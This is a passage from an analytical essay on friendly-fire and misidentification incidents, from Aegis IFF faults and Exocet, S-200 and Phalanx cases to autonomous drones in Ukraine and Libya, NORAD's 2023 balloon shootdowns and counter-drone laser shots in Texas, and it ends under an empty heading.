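The Navy's public explanation focuses mainly on human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account that the IFF malfunction helped make the jets appear as "unknown".

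### Software faults across the fleet

Navy officials were more open about equipment when they briefed reporters. One said that the IFF fault, which affected how different systems exchange data, "was not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". More than 30 American warships had fought in the region. Officials also acknowledged several software problems in Aegis that put crews at risk. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting them and started 15 training initiatives. Officials did not disclose how often the fault had hidden a friendly aircraft from other ships.

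The shootdown looks less like one crew's lapse because the fault existed across the fleet. To the sailors at the consoles it was an input fault, but it originated in software the Navy had supplied. Other crews apparently worked with the same fault without shooting down a friendly jet, so procedures and luck must have made up for it elsewhere.

It is uncertain how often the identification systems on Gettysburg failed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the report in which they broke down 11 times a day on average, but TWZ and Air Force Times don't give this figure. If the figure is right, the systems failed about every two hours, and each new shift should have begun by asking whether they were working.

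Eyer gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. Relying on unnamed people who knew parts of the story, he wrote that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the ship's software: encrypted IFF replies, identity reports sent by aircraft over Link 16, and reports from the sailors who analyse radar emissions. One operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar for the helicopter, lost the jet, and detected it again without its friendly label. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but the message got stuck and he did not also report it aloud.

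Parts of this account fit the Navy's findings, which also describe faulty IFF and a problem with Link 16 identity reports. Press accounts of the investigation do not mention an operator recognising the jet by its emissions, so that claim remains an allegation. If true, it would mean that someone on the ship had identified the jet correctly and the software had prevented the identification from reaching the captain.

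Eyer also described a safeguard in the missile system, which automatically sends an IFF challenge before a launch and blocks the launch if the aircraft answers correctly. But the system treats a lost answer as no answer and allows the launch. The fault that left the jet unidentified could therefore have disabled the last check as well. According to Eyer, the group was under an alert that required ships to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, each lost message made the ship more likely to fire.

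### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. According to CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the US Congressional Research Service also lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire.

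CENTCOM promised an investigation but does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026. The only detailed explanation comes from the press. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a report by the journalist Lara Seligman that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Seligman's report was based on three unnamed people familiar with early accounts, and TWZ could not confirm it.

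If Seligman's sources are right, a pilot made the decision, as in 1994, not a ground battery's crew. Speed alone should have distinguished an F-15E from most drones, but CENTCOM also mentioned Iranian aircraft, so a fast jet was not obviously friendly. Nobody has disclosed whether the F-15Es' IFF was working, whether the pilot challenged them, or whether he saw them. Without those facts, the losses can't be attributed to a bad definition, a faulty input or a pilot's mistake. If one pilot misidentified one formation, the three losses also can't be counted as independent errors.

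### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was rescued. Two days later, in its first public explanation, CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", following several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces in the area (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

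CENTCOM has not disclosed the type of aircraft that fired, the weapon, the sensor readings or the identity that the crew assigned to the F-16. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Daily News. Iran's armed forces had already claimed that another American F-16 shot it down by mistake, while Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account. CENTCOM says a full investigation is under way.

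The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its term for attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces. Cunningham (2026), in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*, quotes the argument that there is nothing friendly about such fire and that troops deserve "the most accurate terminology".

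The old term, though odd, specifies whose forces were hit. In ordinary English, "incorrect targeting" could also describe a strike on a school bus or an empty field, though Parnell's definition excludes both. The new term also implies that the mistake was in choosing the target, before investigators have established whether the crew chose badly or had a faulty IFF set, a lost data link or a wrong track. Anyone searching American records for these incidents will now have to look under both terms.

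## Incident reports: weapons that homed on the wrong object

The crews of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg chose the wrong target before they fired. In other accidents, a person chose a suitable target or switched on a gun for a good reason, but the weapon's sensor then locked onto something else.

A missile has much less information about its target than the person who fired it. A pilot attacking an aircraft carrier knows the type of ship, whose it is and roughly what other ships are nearby. An older radar-guided missile gets a position, an area around it to search, and a rule that amounts to "a strong echo from the sea". If two ships in the area fit the rule, the seeker can distinguish them only by crude differences, such as which echo is nearer or stronger.

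### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired two French radar-guided Exocet anti-ship missiles at the warships around the British carriers HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. The warships launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar, to draw the missiles away. Both Exocets hit Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve men died. Some accounts mention only one hit, but Think Defence quotes the Board of Inquiry's finding of two.

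In the official explanation, recorded in Hansard (1983), the minister Peter Blaker told the British Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area. The pilots had probably aimed at the carrier Hermes. Her report that evening, in the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* file, describes the attack as two Exocets fired at her.

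*Atlantic Conveyor*, a website based on research by Gordon Brooks, reconstructs the last few minutes. The pilots' radar showed one small ship and two large ones, and they gave the missiles the position of the largest. About five miles short of that position, the missiles switched on their own radars. They may have turned towards the chaff at first, passed it and searched again. By then Hermes had turned her bow towards them to reduce her radar echo, while Atlantic Conveyor was turning and exposing more and more of her side. A lookout on Hermes saw a missile approach the carrier, then swing away and hit the container ship.

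That turn may have been a mistake. The ship was steering 170° and the missiles were coming from 310°, so a turn of 40° to port would have put her stern towards them. Hermes told her to steer 040° instead, which would leave her side-on to them. Brooks suggests that someone intended "port 40 degrees" and passed on "port to 040". His explanation is a guess, but neither the admiral nor the captain of Hermes could explain the order when he asked them.

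Brooks describes the ship as almost side-on, which may be an overstatement. The Board of Inquiry recorded that she was turning through about 90 degrees when the missiles hit. If that was her heading, her stern was only 40° away from facing them. Even at that angle, a ship 212 metres long and 28 metres wide shows about 160 metres of width, while Hermes, bow-on, showed less than 50 metres. Width is a rough guide to the strength of a radar echo, but a difference this large makes the reconstruction plausible.

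As far as outsiders can tell, the Exocet's target profile was a large radar echo from the sea within its search area. A carrier and a container ship both have big steel hulls, so both matched. Echo strength could not reliably distinguish them because it depended on which way each ship was pointing. A seeker that compared outlines, as the Naval Strike Missile's does, would have had a better chance of telling them apart. Atlantic Conveyor was full of military equipment, so Argentina still destroyed something of value, but an Exocet would have been just as likely to home on a neutral tanker in the same place.

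### Konarak, 2020

On 10 May 2020 a missile hit the Iranian navy's support ship Konarak during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors and wounding 15. According to the Associated Press' *Iranian navy friendly fire incident kills 19 amid U.S. tension* (2020), state television said Konarak had been putting out practice targets for other ships and had come too close to a target. Iranian media said the frigate Jamaran had fired the missile. Iran International's *Iranian Navy* says the missile reportedly locked on to Konarak because she had not moved far enough away.

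*Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) identifies the missile as a Noor, which is radar-guided. A Jane's analyst quoted by the Associated Press thought this only likely, and Iranian outlets mentioned a new missile under test. If it was a Noor, its target profile was probably much like the Exocet's, which is a strong radar echo from the sea near the expected position. A practice target has to produce such an echo, but a 47-metre ship also produces one, quite possibly stronger.

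Homing on the stronger echo makes sense in war, since a warship matters more than a buoy. In an exercise, though, the strongest echo near the target may come from the ship that has just put the target in the water. The seeker might have separated the two by size, but only by favouring the smaller object, a rule nobody would want in a war. The frigate's crew could more easily have told them apart by radioing Konarak for her position before firing.

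Iranian state television implied that Konarak's crew were at fault, while an army video suggested a technical defect in the missile or electronic warfare. Radio Farda's *Sabotage In Deadly Incident Near Strait Of Hormuz Ruled Out* reports that a military prosecutor later blamed mainly the frigate, for failing to follow notification and safety measures. He also mentioned "field conditions" without explaining them.

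An unnamed Iranian military source said instead that one of Konarak's own mines sank her (*DefenseMirror's Iranian Vessel Exploded Due to Failed Mine-laying, Not Hit by Missile (2020)*). Photographs in *Here's All That's Left Of Iranian Navy Ship Struck By Missile* (Rogoway, 2020) show the superstructure wrecked and the hull still afloat. This damage fits a missile much better than a mine, which explodes beside or beneath the hull.

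### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 2001

On 4 October 2001 a Ukrainian S-200, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, brought down Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces in Crimea had been firing at a target drone. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary in *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, the missile missed the drone and homed on the airliner. The entry also quotes the final investigation report, which traces the missile to a launch site near Feodosia.

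StrategyPage (2001) gives a slightly different sequence, in which another missile had already destroyed the drone, so the S-200 found no target there, searched, and found the airliner. The manufacturer reportedly said this "retargeting" was possible but not supposed to happen, though StrategyPage's short item gives no source for the remark. In both versions, the armed missile kept flying without its intended target.

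Vladimir Rushailo, who led the Russian commission of inquiry, said that the missile flew 154 miles (248 km) in 220 seconds and exploded 15 yards above the aircraft, according to BreakingNews.ie. Its average speed was therefore about 1,100 metres per second, more than three times the speed of sound.

How the seeker picked up the airliner is less certain. In *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, written for Jane's within days of the crash, Felstead attributes it to an active seeker, which transmits its own radar signal. But technical descriptions of the S-200 generally give it a semi-active seeker, which homes on echoes from the battery's radar beam. If so, the battery's radar must have been illuminating the airliner, perhaps because the airliner was beyond the drone in the same beam. The battery's crew could then have ended the attack by switching off the beam.

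The drone and the airliner both reflected radar, and the airliner was much larger. Distance could easily have distinguished them, since the airliner was about 250 km from the launcher, on an international air route at 11,100 metres, while the drone was flying near the Crimean coast for an exercise. The airliner's transponder could also have identified it to air traffic control, but a seeker that only follows a radar echo uses neither the air route nor the transponder.

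Ukraine at first denied that its missile could have reached the airliner. Felstead put the guidance radar's limit at 270 km and the missile's maximum range at 300 km, so the missile could have reached it. By 12 October, the head of Ukraine's security council had said that an unintentional hit might explain the crash (RFE/RL, 2001). Ukraine later paid $200,000 for each victim without accepting legal responsibility, and in 2007 a Kyiv appeals court ruled that the Ukrainian military was not liable.

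During the case, the defence ministry argued that the Soviet-made IFF system would have kept the missile from striking a Soviet-made airliner. This argument is weak because IFF relies on the code an aircraft's transponder sends back, regardless of who built the aircraft.

### The Russian Il-20, 2018

On 17 September 2018, soon after an Israeli air raid, a Syrian S-200 missile shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft off Latakia, killing all 15 people on board. Russia's defence ministry accused Israeli F-16 pilots of using the Il-20 as cover and said the missile hit it because it reflected far more radar energy than a fighter. According to AVIONEWS's *Russian aircraft shot down*, the Israeli air force, after an initial inquiry, blamed extensive and inaccurate Syrian fire and said the F-16s were already outside Syrian airspace when the missile hit.

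If Russia is right, the missile was meant for a fighter and homed on the Il-20's stronger echo. If Israel is right, the Syrian crew may have misidentified the Il-20 and fired at it from the start. Both governments had strong reasons to blame someone else, so the case is poor evidence that seekers switch targets. Under either account, a friendly IFF reply could have distinguished the Il-20 from an F-16 if the Syrian battery could read Russian codes.

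### Missouri and the chaff, 1991

The Phalanx gun fires unguided shells, so its targeting errors occur when its radar selects a target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode. When Missouri launched chaff, the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate by Missouri's former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

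The Department of Defense places the burst during a real attack, when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile and a British destroyer shot it down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm. In this version, another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch and warned the others. Missouri launched chaff in response, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff. TWZ adds that the gun had not fired in the real attack because the Silkworm was out of range.

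Chaff and anti-ship missiles both reflect radar and appear in the air near a ship, but chaff slows down almost at once and then drifts with the wind, while a missile covers hundreds of metres per second. Phalanx measures speed, so it had the reading needed to reject the chaff. The Department of Defense states that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not name a faulty part. The gun's speed threshold may have been too low, its radar may have measured the fresh chaff badly, or something may have broken, and only the first would be a specification error.

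### The A-6 and its target, 1996

On 4 June 1996 a US Navy A-6E bomber was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, so the crew could practise with their Phalanx gun. The gun shot down the bomber instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from Yūgiri picked them up. The Japanese inquiry blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for not noticing, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). Early reports, such as the same newspaper's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), had mentioned a possible mechanical problem.

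A cable joined the bomber and the target, so they had the same course and almost the same speed and height. The bomber is far larger, but the exercise planners had used a target made of radar-reflecting material, which reduced the difference in their radar returns. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the speed as 340 knots. That is well below the 500-knot minimum in the Navy's sample doctrine, so a gun set to that minimum would not have engaged either object. Any setting that allowed the gun to engage the target would have allowed it to engage the bomber too.

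The remaining difference was that the bomber came first, and the target followed after a gap that depended on the length of the cable. US officials put the length at about 2.5 miles, or 23 seconds at 340 knots. A Japanese official told Reuters that it was 100 metres, or just over half a second. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives 5.5 to 6 km, though from unofficial sources. The longer figures are much more believable, because firing 50 rounds per second at something 100 metres behind a crewed aircraft would have been reckless even if the radar had locked on to the target.

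This accident could have happened with every part of Phalanx working. The crew enabled the gun while the bomber was the only large object approaching. The cameras on the later Block 1B version might have shown an operator that the gun was pointing at the bomber.

### A rule looser than the choice

The Argentine pilots chose the largest ship on their radar, the Iranian frigate's crew chose a practice target, and the Ukrainian battery chose a drone. All three choices were sensible, but in flight the missiles followed a looser rule, closer to "a good echo in roughly this direction". The carrier turned end-on, the practice target had a ship beside it, and the S-200 either missed its drone or arrived after the drone was gone. In each case, another object fitted the looser rule at least as well as the intended target.

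This is a specification error, but designers accept part of it on purpose. A ship's radar echo changes as it turns, and the ship moves during the missile's flight, so a seeker that accepted only the exact echo the pilot had picked would often lose the right ship. Designers have to allow for these changes, and the allowance can be wide enough that the seeker also accepts nearby objects.

The Phalanx cases fit this pattern less well. Nobody had picked a particular target for Jarrett's gun, which was set to engage anything that met its criteria. Yūgiri's crew had picked a target, but they enabled the gun when a different object matched its criteria better.

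### Safeguards and what they would have stopped

Designers and crews can make up for a loose signature by restricting where and when the weapon may act. Four such restrictions are common:

- A search limit makes the seeker ignore anything outside a set area, or destroys the missile after a set distance or time.
- A minimum range keeps the seeker off, or the warhead unarmed, until the missile is well clear of the launcher and any ships near it.
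- An abort link lets the crew destroy or divert the missile by radio.
- A safe sector is a direction or zone into which the weapon will not fire.

The table estimates what each would have done. It omits the Il-20, because the facts are too disputed.

| Object hit | Search limit | Minimum range | Abort link | Safe sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor | Perhaps, if slightly tighter | No | Unlikely | No |
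| Konarak | Only if she was outside it | Only if she was well short of the target | Perhaps | Yes, if it covered her position |
| Flight 1812 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes, if it covered the air route |
| Missouri | No | No | No | Yes |
| A-6E | No | No | No | Yes, if it moved with the aircraft |

A search limit would have helped most with Flight 1812. A timer that destroyed the S-200 after 100 seconds would have stopped it tens of kilometres short of the airliner, and should still have left plenty of time to reach a drone near the coast. Ships sailing together are much harder to separate with a search limit. Brooks allows about three minutes between the detection of the Exocets and their arrival, in which time a carrier at 25 knots moves 1.25 nautical miles. The search area has to extend at least that far in every direction, or the missile may miss the carrier. One sailor remembered Atlantic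 Conveyor as only about a mile from his frigate. A tighter limit might have excluded her, but only by luck, because she happened to be at the edge.

An abort link is useful only if someone knows the missile has gone astray. The S-200 was in the air for nearly four minutes, long enough to act, but the crew may not have known where it was. Sergei Balabanov, a retired Ukrainian security officer, told the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the man in charge of the firing had cited a psychic who "saw" the missile fall into the sea. Russia's Investigative Committee republished the interview, so it may be partisan. If the story is true, it suggests he had no good evidence of where the missile had gone. Felstead also thought the missile might not have responded to an abort command. The Argentine pilots had turned for home after launch and could not have followed events around the carriers.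 No link can recall a shell, and a Phalanx burst may last only a second or two.

In theory, safe sectors look like the best option because they require no judgement about what the object is. But a missile with a range of 300 km can cross most of the Black Sea from Crimea, so a sector that kept it away from every air route would have left little room for the exercise. Closing the route for an hour would have been simpler. Balabanov said he had opposed firing S-200s over the Black Sea at all, and gave many reasons.

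A short-range gun loses much less coverage to a safe sector. Missouri was about 270 metres long, so at two to three miles it took up no more than five degrees of Jarrett's horizon. Blocking ten degrees around Missouri would have left the gun free to fire across 97% of the compass, though it could not have stopped a missile that came in over the battleship. A person, or software with a good track of Missouri, would also have had to keep moving the blocked sector as the two ships changed position.

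## Field reports: drones, decoys and balloons

After a Ukrainian missile hit the Siberia Airlines flight in 2001, a commission of inquiry, a court case and several years of argument followed. Weapons in a current war seldom get that much scrutiny. Outsiders learn about them mostly from soldiers, manufacturers, officials and people who examine wreckage, and nearly all of these sources have a stake in how the weapons are judged.

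### Drones that hold a lock

With most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, an operator chooses the target, and the software then holds a lock on it without recognising what it is. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains that until the summer of 2026 both armies had used machine vision at scale only for this last stage of an attack.

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A unit needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12% success rate, and one or two at 75%. A large gain is plausible because the software takes over where jamming and low flight tend to break the pilot's link to the drone.

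The size of the gain is less certain. Bondar's figures did not come from a controlled comparison, and the starting point varies between sources. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. A rise from there to 70–80% would be a two- to fourfold improvement instead of a four- to eightfold one. Crews may also save the more expensive drones for good weather and clear targets, which would make the software seem more effective than it is.

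None of these percentages measures whether the target was recognized correctly. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for an army van and the drone follows it, the tracker still counts as successful.

Ukrainian crews also use recognisers to help the pilot. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian-language report by Мартищенко for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic remark that the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a box on it before a person notices it. The remark is good evidence that the boxes are useful, but a pilot who is pleased with the boxes on real tanks may not be counting false detections, such as boxes on haystacks.

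### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest public evidence of a drone choosing its own target in this war concerns a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported large numbers of AI-equipped Molniyas over the city and said that ordinary drone detectors might not give early warning of them.

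According to Ukrainian experts and officials, whose findings Meduza summarises, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the drone picks its final target itself on the approach. Different findings support different parts of this account.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator's link, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody steered the drones at the end | Whether they searched for an object or flew to a fixed point |
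| A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, in the wreckage | The drones could run a recogniser | Whether they did, since the same computer can handle navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with its camera view | How it picked a final target |
| Code listing the kinds of target it had learned to attack | Engineers had trained a recogniser | What the software detected in the last seconds |

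The code is the most important finding and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Ukrainian officials described it to reporters but have not published it. The evidence for the computers is stronger. Reporters photographed them in two other drones, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia identified its product from the photographs. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

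Even if the Ukrainian account is fully accurate, a recognition error probably didn't cause the deaths. The engineers had reportedly trained the software to find propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached one. The people who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city could expect it to kill customers whether or not the recogniser worked.

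Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system. It is good evidence that Russia has used such drones over a city, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often they pick the wrong object. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is running its own tests of drones that select targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, but reporters have very little access to the area.

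### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Writers cite an older case much more often. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described how forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had retreated during fighting near Tripoli the year before. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating forces and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

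The panel had not established that a robot had killed people on its own initiative, but many news stories reported this as the first such case. The panel's sentence joins ordinary drones and autonomous weapons with an "or", so a reader can't tell which of them hit a given convoy. The report doesn't name anyone killed by a Kargu-2, identify an attack in which the weapon was in an autonomous mode, or explain how the panel learned what the software was programmed to do.

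The missing data link does not prove that the Kargu-2 chose its own target, because a drone that has locked onto a truck chosen by its pilot can also finish the attack without a link. The word "find" does suggest a search, but the panel did not say what class of target the weapon would search for. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, though he had a commercial reason to say so. The panel was there to investigate breaches of the UN arms embargo, and it did establish one by showing that the weapon had reached Libya.

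### Decoys and altered outlines

An opponent who knows what signature a weapon uses to identify targets can cause false alarms by putting out cheap decoys that match it, or cause misses by changing the real targets until they no longer match.

Ukraine used wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, as decoys. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in August 2022 that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in making the decoys sound successful, but a US diplomat's remark that Russia had claimed to have hit more of the launchers than America had sent gives their account some support. People watching drone video identified the copies as real launchers, and the missiles then flew to the position they were given. A person who identifies targets by outline alone can be fooled in much the same way as a machine that does so.

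Decoys work mainly by lowering the base rate, the share of apparent targets that are real. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and sets out 40 decoys that its enemy can't distinguish from them. The enemy's sensors may detect launchers as well as before, but on average only one in five of the objects it attacks will be real. As when two armies drive the same tank, the enemy needs to measure something else, such as heat or radio traffic, which gives the army a reason to imitate that too.

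Russia's bombers are an example of the second method. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of parked aircraft, and commentators proposed several explanations. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military command for the Middle East, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. That fits what laboratory tests show about unfamiliar images, but she gave no accuracy figures, and nobody has shown that the tyres saved a bomber. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, the published video showed tyres on some of the bombers, but people were steering most of the drones.

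A broad target profile, such as "a large warm vehicle", is easy for a decoy to match and hard for a real vehicle to avoid matching. A narrower profile, such as a specific outline seen from above, is harder to imitate, but a modest change to the real object may stop it from matching.

The more an opponent can learn about the profile, the faster he can respond. With an older missile, he has to guess the profile from what it hits. The Molniya computers were unencrypted, so if the Ukrainian account is correct, Ukrainian experts could read the list of target classes from a drone that had failed to explode.

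### The radar filters of February 2023

Deception isn't needed to fill a profile with harmless objects. In early 2023 North America's air defenders did it by changing a setting.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, then changed its radar filters. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, described the change in a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Radars discard echoes outside certain speed limits, which he called velocity gates, because an operator who saw everything moving between zero and about 100 would have far more on the screen. NORAD adjusted some of the gates to show smaller and slower objects. Other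 filters use size and altitude. According to FlightGlobal, all these filters are meant to keep things like wildlife and clouds from raising alerts. A retired Canadian general interviewed in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* also said that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators.

The old gates made sense because NORAD expected bombers and missiles, which fly much faster than a balloon drifting on the wind. The Chinese balloon showed that the filters could exclude something the defenders wanted to see. Loosening them should have produced fewer misses and more false alarms, as loosening any threshold does.

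Fighters shot down three unidentified objects in the next few days, over Alaska on 10 February, Yukon on the 11th and Lake Huron on the 12th. VanHerck believed that NORAD, in its nearly 65 years, had never before used force against anything in American airspace. On 16 February President Biden said that the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He also said that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky, and that the defenders were just seeing more of them (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023).

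That makes the episode unusually close to an experiment, because the threshold changed while the sky stayed roughly the same. It wasn't a clean one, because operators were also on heightened alert, according to VanHerck, and politicians were probably more willing to approve a shot after a week of headlines about the Chinese balloon.

The base rate of spy balloons was also very low. In 2023 the US National Weather Service launched balloons twice a day from about 90 places, or more than 1,400 in the eight days between the first shootdown and the last. Only one spy balloon was known, so nearly any slow object that passed the new gates was going to be harmless.

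People were supposed to identify what the radar couldn't, and the Lake Huron object shows how hard that was. Radar operators first picked it up near the Canadian border on 11 February. Fighters searched at dusk and found nothing, the operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. An intermittent contact, probably the same object, appeared over Wisconsin the next day. Pilots who did get close to these objects flew past far too fast to describe them reliably. The looser filter therefore gave operators and pilots more objects to check, but they could rarely identify them.

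Whether the three shots were errors depends on what the defenders intended to hit. If they intended to hit foreign surveillance craft, all three were probably false alarms. But VanHerck had judged before firing that the Lake Huron object was no military threat, and Melissa Dalton, the Pentagon official at the same briefing, gave two other reasons for the shootdowns: the objects had flown near sensitive military sites, and they were at heights where they could endanger airliners. The second reason also applies to a weather balloon. The defenders were in effect shooting at things because they could not identify them. This is close to Patriot's "weapons free" rule, except that every shot here needed approval from the top of a government.

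Three cases are also very few. None was a confirmed spy balloon, but if the three are treated as a random sample, real targets could still have made up as much as 63% of the objects that passed both stages.

Nobody has publicly established what any of the objects was. CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron* cites Canadian documents showing that police recovered debris from the lake shore in March 2023, including a module from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment. In an email, police called the link to the shootdown "uncertain". An Illinois hobby club lost contact with a small radio balloon near Yukon at about the time of the second shootdown. Balloons of that kind can cost as little as $12. The club's balloon may well have been the target, but searchers gave up without finding any wreckage from that shootdown.

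Biden ordered "sharper rules" to separate objects that need action from those that don't. The rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether NORAD narrowed its radar gates again or just became less willing to shoot.

### Two laser shots in Texas

Three years later, defenders on the Mexican border had a similar problem with smaller objects. Smugglers fly drones there, and officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the second half of 2024, about 150 a day.

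In February 2026, American forces or border officers fired a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an army base at El Paso. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had not been consulted, closed the city's airspace for several hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a Mexican cartel's drone and announced that "the threat has been neutralized". But an unnamed official soon told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon made of mylar, a shiny plastic film. An unnamed source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) and an unnamed official in Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* also called it a balloon.

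These accounts differ on who fired the laser and whether it hit anything. NPR's source said that Customs and Border Protection fired it with the Pentagon's permission, and ABC's sources also attributed the shot to the agency's parent department, while Fox reported that the military fired it. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the border agency fired but hit nothing. A party balloon is the most likely explanation, since three outlets reported it despite the government's conflicting public account. But the three may have spoken to the same official, and no agency has confirmed it on the record.

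The evidence for the second case is firmer. On 26 February members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. Funk and Toropin (2026) report in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* that the resulting airspace closure was around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the agencies involved acknowledged acting against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from towns and airliners, but did not explain what had made it seem threatening.

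The balloon, if it was one, looks like a specification error or a hasty identification. Balloons drift with the wind and drones usually don't, so a longer look might have told them apart. The border agency's drone is a different problem, because a government drone and a smuggler's drone can fly at the same speed and height and may even be the same commercial model. The laser crew therefore needed to know where friendly drones were flying. If nobody had told them, this was the same kind of input fault that left the Patriot crew in Kuwait on its own. The lawmakers suspected something similar, and complained that the administration had sidestepped a bill meant to improve drone operators' training and communication between the agencies.

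Both cases became public largely because the aviation authority closed airspace, which stranded passengers in the first case and made people ask why. A laser that burns a balloon over desert, far from any airport, would probably never make the news.

### Successes on video, failures in pieces

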